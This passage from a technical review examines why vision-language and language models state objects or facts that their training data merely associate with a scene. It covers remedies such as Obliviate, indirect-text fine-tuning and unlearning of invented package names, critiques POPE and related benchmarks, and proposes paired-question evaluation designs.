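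This training only slightly lowered LLaVA's scores on general tests of visual question answering. When Yang and colleagues added their pictures to SENTINEL's data, contrasting each one with its unedited original, mentions of hidden objects fell to 8.6%, but scores on all four general tests were 0.4 to 1.4 points lower than with SENTINEL alone. The researchers suggest that this training also suppresses knowledge the model had used to interpret unclear parts of a picture, and makes it less likely to give details.

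Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) provide clearer evidence of this trade-off in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination*. They covered objects in 500 COCO photographs from the models' training data and asked the models whether the objects were there. LLaVA-1.5-7B correctly answered "no" only 49% of the time. Size did not help, since Qwen2-VL was right 64% of the time with 72 billion parameters and 94% of the time with 2 billion.

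Simple classifiers that used a model's internal states correctly classified objects as present or absent in a picture about 95% of the time, compared with about 81% for the model's own answers. Li and colleagues concluded that the main fault was in the output layer, which turns internal states into words. For a picture with a remote control, this layer gave relatively high scores to "TV" and "laptop", although neither was in the picture.

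Their remedy, Obliviate, changes only that layer. The model describes its training pictures again, and a program finds the phrases that mention invented objects. Training then lowers the probability of those phrases while continuing to reinforce correct captions. LLaVA's rate of correct "no" answers about absent objects rose from 49% to 84%, but its rate of correct "yes" answers about visible objects fell from 95% to 82%, as calculated from the published scores. Overall accuracy still improved from 72% to 83%.

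In free captions, Obliviate reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions with invented objects from 46.7% to 34.7%. It made almost no difference for the better model, Qwen2-VL-72B, whose share went from 15.4% to 15.2%.

Edited pictures can also help without retraining. *Fighting Hallucinations with Counterfactuals* (2026) describes a method that uses 25,000 edited pictures to find patterns in a model's internal features that accompany hallucination, then removes those patterns each time the model runs. The method leaves the learned associations in place.

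### Writing facts indirectly

Developers may be able to weaken a misleading association without removing any facts. In their experiment with invented countries and cities, Zhang and colleagues compared plain statements of each fact with text that only implied it. With real names, the indirect version would read roughly "London is red, Paris is green, Rome is blue, and the capital of France is green." All three cities appear once with France, so co-occurrence does not favour Paris, and the model has to use the colour to connect the city to the country.

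To find where the model stored each kind of knowledge, they restored its layers to their state before fine-tuning, a few at a time, and observed which abilities disappeared. After training on plain statements, answers to simple questions depended on the middle layers. Multiple-choice answers, which require more than repeating a familiar pairing, depended on the lowest third. After training on indirect text, both kinds of answer depended on the lowest third. They concluded that the middle layers mainly store co-occurrence and the lower layers store the factual relation.

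This suggested a second remedy for cases where only plain statements are available. Once a model can predict the statements from co-occurrence, its loss can fall no further, so training does not teach the lower layers the relation. Zhang and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the model, restored the upper two-thirds of its layers to their earlier state, and fine-tuned it again. Training only the lower third from the start did not work as well, probably because those layers then learned the co-occurrence too.

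These are the shares of questions requiring two or more linked facts that the LLaMA 3 models answered correctly:

| Training | Invented facts, 8B | Recent Wikipedia facts, 8B | Recent Wikipedia facts, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statements | 38.8% | 61.3% | 77.9% |
| Plain statements, with reset | 51.2% | 66.2% | 80.1% |
| Indirect text | 92.5% | 74.6% | 85.7% |

Indirect text was the better remedy, though its advantage was smaller for real facts. It lowered accuracy on simple questions about the Wikipedia facts by less than one percentage point. Unlike removal, it doesn't force a choice between weakening an association and keeping a fact.

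However, the tests measured whether a model could reason with new facts, not whether it would still use them when there was a strong competing answer. Copperton, for example, had no famous wrong city competing with it. All the experiments also used fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues note that turning ordinary text into indirect text might require another language model, and they did not attempt it. The reset method is also harder to apply when training from scratch, because the model has no earlier trained state to return to.

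### Unlearning invented package names

When a program can check the output, developers can target the false statements directly. *LLM Ghostbusters* (Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this for Python packages, called adaptive unlearning. The model writes code and lists the packages it needs, and a program looks up each name in a copy of the package registry. Training then makes the real names more probable and the invented ones less probable, while keeping the rest of the text close to what the model would have written before. When a request no longer produces invented names, the model rewords it and the process continues.

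In one example, a user asked for a web framework that supports the WSGI and ASGI standards. The model at first recommended "wsgi" and "asgi", nonexistent packages whose names it copied from the request. After training, it recommended the real packages "uvicorn" and "wsgiref".

| Model | Invented names before | Invented names after | Average coding score before | Average coding score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
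| DeepSeek-Coder, 7B | 21.2% | 2.6% | 67.0 | 68.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder, 16B | 27.8% | 6.1% | 77.4 | 73.2 |

Both parts of the training mattered for the smaller model, since only making real names more likely, or only making invented ones less likely, left its rate at about 12%. For the larger model, most of the improvement came from making invented names less likely. Spracklen and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the larger model lost coding ability because it uses only some of its parameters for each token, which scatters the effect of the training.

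The results may not extend to new tasks. Training began with only 20 requests, chosen because they produced many invented names, and the 40 test requests were two rewordings of each. The test therefore shows that the improvement holds when the requests are reworded. A model that had learned which packages suit those 20 tasks would also do well on this test.

The registry check accepts any real package, so a model could score well by recommending popular packages that do not suit the task. That would replace an invented name with an association error. If an attacker had already registered an invented name, training would reinforce the model's use of that name. The method also needs a reliable list of valid answers, which exists for packages and scholarly references but not for most facts.

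Adaptive unlearning works the same way whether an invented name came from an association or a guess, so its success doesn't favour either explanation.

### What nobody has tested in pretraining

All the changes described so far involved small models, captioning models or extra training of finished models. The overshadowing experiments trained language models from scratch, but only on small amounts of artificial text. Nobody has published a comparison of large language models trained from scratch on sets of ordinary text that differ only in how often particular names appear together.

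Flattening the co-occurrence counts in a whole corpus would also be impractical. A million names form about 500 billion pairs, and most documents contain many of them. A document with 50 names contains 1,225 pairs, so deleting it to weaken one pair would change the counts for 1,224 others. Developers would have to focus on pairs they know are misleading, which again requires a list of correct answers. Adding a short statement of a rare fact has fewer side effects, because it changes the counts only for the few pairs it contains.

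A useful first experiment would train three models. The first would get a public corpus plus more text from the same source. The second would get the corpus plus the same amount of text stating rare facts that compete with a more common association. The third would get the original corpus with some statements of those common associations replaced by unrelated text. If most errors come from missing facts, the replacement should help little. If most come from common associations overriding facts the model has learned, the replacement should help about as much as adding enough statements of the rare facts to reach the same ratio of rare to common statements, and more text from the same source should help least.

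## What follows for the design of evaluations

Developers who change their training data to reduce association errors need a test that can detect the improvement. An average score on ordinary questions detects it poorly, because the usual answer to most of them is right. If 95 of 100 photographed kitchens have a sink, a model that reports a sink whenever it recognises a kitchen is right 95% of the time. A model that checks each picture but overlooks a few sinks could easily score lower.

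Adding questions about absent objects doesn't solve the problem by itself. A model can correctly deny that a kitchen contains a surfboard without examining the picture closely, because surfboards rarely appear in kitchens.

Li and colleagues, who built the ORIC test of out-of-place objects, measured the size of this effect. They took 50 questions from an older benchmark in which the right answer agreed with the scene, then changed the object but kept the picture and the right answer. For a picture of a baseball field, they replaced a question about a bat with one about a vehicle, which was also in the picture. Four models, including GPT-5, had F1 scores of 96 to 100 on the original questions and 58 to 61 on the new ones. This is a very large drop, although some of the new objects may also have been harder to see, and 50 handwritten questions give only a rough estimate.

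### Three ways of choosing an absent object

The older benchmark is POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), which Li, Du and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*. For each of 500 COCO photographs, it has three yes-or-no questions about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. Its three versions differ only in how they choose the absent objects:

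- **Random:** any objects that are not in the picture.
- **Popular:** the absent objects that are most common in the whole collection.
- **Adversarial:** the absent objects that most often appear with the objects in the picture.

Because the pictures and the "yes" questions stay the same, any difference between versions comes from the absent objects. These are the original results for two models of 2023, with the rates of false "yes" answers worked out from the published scores:

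| Absent objects | InstructBLIP, accuracy | InstructBLIP, false "yes" | MiniGPT-4, accuracy | MiniGPT-4, false "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 88.7% | 16.5% | 77.8% | 27.0% |
| Popular | 81.4% | 31.2% | 68.3% | 45.8% |
| Adversarial | 74.4% | 44.6% | 66.6% | 50.1% |

Accuracy understates the effect, since half the questions concern objects that are present. InstructBLIP's accuracy fell by 14 percentage points between the random and adversarial versions, while its rate of false "yes" answers about absent objects rose by 28 points.

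Only part of that rise comes from association, because objects that often appear with others also tend to be common overall. The popular version is therefore a better baseline than the random one. Compared with the popular version, co-occurrence added 13 points for InstructBLIP and 4 for MiniGPT-4. This comparison is still rough because POPE ranks objects by raw counts instead of pointwise mutual information (PMI). A very common object can therefore be on both the popular and co-occurrence lists, which makes association look weaker than it is.

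The drop is also uninformative for a model that answers "yes" to almost every question. Three of the five original models answered "yes" at least 95% of the time, and LLaVA's accuracy fell only from 54.4% to 50.8% because it had almost no room to get worse.

The other two models, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4, gave answers that matched their free captions. They answered "no" about 2,748 objects, and their captions mentioned only five of these. A yes-or-no test can therefore reveal something about captioning, at least in models of that generation.

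### Labels that follow the same pattern

POPE takes its answers from COCO's labels, which contain mistakes. For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people check all 500 pictures. Of the questions labelled "yes", 9.3% had the wrong label and another 13.8% were debatable, such as whether a teddy bear counts as a bear. Of the questions labelled "no", 1.6% had a wrong or debatable label in the random version, 7.0% in the popular version and 9.5% in the adversarial version.

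This pattern matters for measuring association. An object that usually accompanies a scene is more likely to be there unnoticed, like a person in the background or a chair hidden behind a tennis player. A model that correctly reports it gets marked wrong, and the mistake counts as evidence of association. The published tables allow an estimate of the damage. For each model, one can subtract the number of false "yes" answers in the random version from the number in the adversarial version:

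| Model | Extra false "yes" answers, original labels | Extra false "yes" answers, corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 301 | 206 |
| Ovis2-8B | 110 | 69 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 100 | 52 |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 54 | 28 |

Across all 17 models, the correction removed 28% to 48% of the apparent effect. A real effect remains in every model, but anyone who used the original labels would have overestimated it.

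The correction also changed the ranking. On the average of the three versions, InternVL2.5-26B fell from first to tenth, and InternVL2.5-78B rose from twelfth to second.

These two models also show that good scores can hide a difference. With corrected labels and random objects, the smaller model's F1 score was 95.0 and the larger model's was 95.5. With adversarial objects, which suit the scene, the scores were 87.7 and 93.1. The smaller model found more of the objects that were present, which made up for its false reports when the questions were about random objects but not when they were about adversarial ones.

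However, a larger drop doesn't necessarily mean a stronger association. By Bayes' rule, a scene multiplies the odds of a "yes", so the same association adds more percentage points for a model that already answers "yes" more often. InternVL2.5-26B's false "yes" rate rose by 14 points between the two versions and InternVL2.5-78B's by 4. The increases in odds were much closer, at about 3.6-fold and 2.9-fold. An evaluation should report the change in both percentage points and odds.

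Correcting POPE's labels does not make it harder. Neuhaus and Hein found that many of the models they tested were right more than 90% of the time about both present and absent objects, and recommend adding a test with harder absent objects. Researchers still use POPE, sometimes with changes. *Mask What Matters* (2026) uses the corrected labels for the COCO questions, and *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) adds 9,000 questions about a second collection of photographs.

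### Being right once and being right every time

Averages also hide whether a model is reliable. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested reliability with 544 short tasks, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The tasks form 136 families of four. Tasks in a family require the same skill but differ in names, wording or layout. Each of 18 models attempted each task six times, and the paper uses the results to estimate how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it attempted each task in a family four times.

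| Model | Right on a single try | All 16 right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The first five models are the best on the test and average 86% on the stricter measure. Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try but 29.4 points behind when every answer must be right.

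Kelly and colleagues call the stricter measure a model's floor. A model's ceiling is the chance that at least one of its 16 answers is right, which is 100% for all five. The researchers conclude that models rarely fail these tasks for lack of ability, but this ceiling is very easy to reach. Someone guessing among four options would be right at least once in 16 tries 99% of the time, and one success on an easier member of the family is enough.

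The results for individual tasks are more informative. GPT-6.2 Astra was right at least once in four tries on 97.9% of tasks and right all four times on 97.5%. Nearly all its errors came from the roughly 2% of tasks that it got wrong in all four tries. Across the 18 models, about half the shortfall on the stricter measure came from tasks that a model failed in all six attempts, and the rest from tasks it got right only some of the time.

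Repeating a question exposes inconsistent answers, but a strong association should produce the same wrong answer each time. Varying the question would help if some versions removed the association. These variants were not designed to do that, so the floor mixes any errors caused by association with other failures.

In one family of spatial tasks, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, while the other three versions produced only 11 wrong answers in total. Those models might share a misleading association, or the picture in that version might be hard for them to read.

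A language model also sorted the wrong answers by cause. It attributed 73% to errors in visual perception and 8% to the tested model solving the familiar version of an altered puzzle or accepting a false premise. The 8% are the most likely to be association errors, but the true share could be higher, because a model may also misread a picture by reporting what such a scene usually contains.

### A design in five steps

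An evaluation aimed at association errors needs to vary the association deliberately and keep everything else as similar as possible. One design would have five steps:

1. Count how often the right answer and the plausible wrong answers appear with the subject in the training data. Convert the counts to PMI, so that "London" does not seem closely associated with everyone.
2. Pair each question whose usual answer is right with one whose usual answer is wrong. Match the two for how well known the subject is and how often the data state the fact.
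3. Score a rule that uses only the counts and always gives the most strongly associated answer.
4. Ask for the deciding fact separately, in a new conversation and in several wordings.
5. Record right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately, and tell the model the penalty for a wrong answer.

The pairs will look different in each field. For captioning, they could be matched photographs of kitchens with and without a sink. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) includes pictures of 91 well-known animals with an extra leg, and an evaluator could pair each one with a picture of the ordinary animal. For factual recall, a pair could be two equally obscure British musicians, one born in London and the other in Hull.

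For code, the task could be to write the command that installs a package. One question could be about NumPy, whose package and import names are the same, and the other about scikit-learn, whose names differ. Checking that the named package exists in a live registry would not be enough, so the evaluator must also compare the answer with the correct name.

Scoring questions in pairs makes it harder for a model to benefit from a general habit, such as always answering "yes". That habit gets half of a balanced set of yes-or-no questions right, but no pairs right if one question in each pair requires a "no". Two benchmarks score this way. MME's stricter score counts an image only if the model answers both questions about it correctly, according to *Mask What Matters*. *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026) describes HallusionBench, whose 1,129 questions form control groups to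 test whether answers depend on the picture. GPT-4V, an early model, got only 31.4% of HallusionBench's question pairs right.

If the rule based on counts scores as well as the models do, the test cannot distinguish knowledge from association. The evaluator should also compare each wrong answer that is strongly associated with the subject to another wrong answer that is equally common overall but has no special link to the subject. The analysis of GPT-J's errors lacks this baseline.

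Separate questions about the deciding fact, like TrapQA's probes, help distinguish an override from a guess. There don't need to be many of them. When Kim and colleagues sorted errors by whether any rewording produced the right answer, 10 rewordings gave nearly the same classification as 30. An evaluator should still require more than one correct answer, since a single one could be a lucky guess.

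Too few evaluations record refusals separately. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that 35% defined the term as a confident or plausible error. In their survey of 24 lead authors, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so.

### A worked example

Suppose two models answer 1,000 questions about people's birthplaces. For 900 of the people, the place that appears most often with their name is the right answer, and for the other 100 it is not.

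| Right answers | Model A | Model B | Rule based on counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual answer is right (900 questions) | 810 | 855 | 900 |
| Usual answer is wrong (100 questions) | 60 | 15 | 0 |
| Average over all 1,000 | 87% | 87% | 90% |

The models tie at 87%, and the rule beats both even though it uses only counts. If half the questions broke the pattern, Model A would score 75%, Model B 55% and the rule 50%. The evaluator can still report the 87% average as an estimate for ordinary use, provided that one question in ten also breaks the pattern there.

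The remaining steps help to explain Model B's errors. These are the results for the 100 questions whose usual answer is wrong:

| Response | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 15 |
| Declined | 25 | 5 |
| Wrong, gave the usual answer, can state the fact elsewhere | 3 | 54 |
| Wrong, gave the usual answer, cannot state the fact elsewhere | 6 | 18 |
| Wrong, gave another answer | 6 | 8 |

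Model B gave the usual answer in 72 of its 80 errors. In 54 of those 72, it could state the right birthplace elsewhere, so the usual answer plausibly overrode the correct one. The other 18 look like guesses. More statements of the missing facts might help with those 18, but Model B apparently already has the facts for the 54.

Some of the 54 errors could be ordinary retrieval failures that happened to produce the usual answer. The 900 questions where the usual answer is right cannot show how many, because the association helps the model answer them. A third group of questions, about people with no strongly associated place, would give a fairer estimate.

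How an evaluation scores refusals also changes the comparison. If the penalty for a wrong answer is three points, as it is under the confidence-threshold rule at 75%, Model A earns 60 − 45 = 15 points on these questions and Model B loses 225.

The gap between these models is large enough to detect with 100 questions. Two equally good models could easily differ by ten points on that many questions, so detecting a small improvement would take many more pairs.

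### When the training data are closed

Outside researchers cannot carry out the first step for most leading models, so they need a substitute for the counts. Studies offer three: the Wikipedia overlap from the study of SimpleQA errors, the CLIP scores that Li and colleagues used, and the human word associations behind the everyday questions in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*.

Co-occurrence in Wikipedia, CLIP scores and people's associations each measure something slightly different from co-occurrence in the training data. Wikipedia is a small and unusually tidy part of that data. CLIP scores also reflect visual resemblance, and people's associations reflect experience as well as reading.

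A poor substitute makes the effect look smaller. Suppose a model is right on 90% of questions whose usual answer is right and 50% of questions whose usual answer is wrong, a gap of 40 points. If the substitute puts 20% of each kind in the wrong group, the measured scores are 82% and 58%, and the gap shrinks to 24 points. Finding no gap with a poor substitute is therefore weak evidence that association has no effect.

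Researchers could check a substitute for co-occurrence counts on a model with public training data, such as Olmo, by sorting the same questions with the substitute and with the real counts. If the two results agree, researchers could have some confidence in using the substitute on other models, though less for obscure subjects. Evaluators could also send developers a long list of name pairs, including many decoys, and developers could return only the counts, without publishing their training text.

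### Tests made from questions that models fail

A common shortcut is to keep the questions that current models get wrong. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, excluded any question that a leading model could answer (University of Sydney, 2026). *Humanity's First Exam* used a milder filter on much easier tasks, keeping a task only if at least one model failed it at least once.

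Keeping only the questions that a model fails raises the share of faulty questions. Suppose 20 of 1,000 candidate questions have a wrong reference answer, and a model answers 90% of the other 980 correctly. It fails 98 of the sound questions and is also marked wrong on all 20 faulty ones. Faulty questions therefore rise from 2% of the candidates to 17% of those kept.

The numbers above are invented, but real benchmarks also contain wrong reference answers and flawed questions. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely examined 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and found 16 whose reference answer was wrong or made no physical sense. Kelly and colleagues removed 115 of 251 families after checking for ambiguous questions, wrong reference answers and variants that changed the task. The risk is especially high for association errors, since POPE's labels were less reliable for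 absent objects that suited the scene.

Keeping only the questions that certain models got wrong also puts those models at a disadvantage, since they got some of them wrong by bad luck. The resulting error rate can't be used to estimate how often models fail in ordinary use.

Choosing questions by their counts avoids both problems, but many of the resulting questions may be too easy, like the one about Canada's capital. An evaluator could concentrate on facts that appear only a few times in the training data and have a much more common rival, then keep every sound question in that group whether or not a model fails it. The answers would have to stay private, because publishing them would add statements of those rare facts to the text that later models train on.
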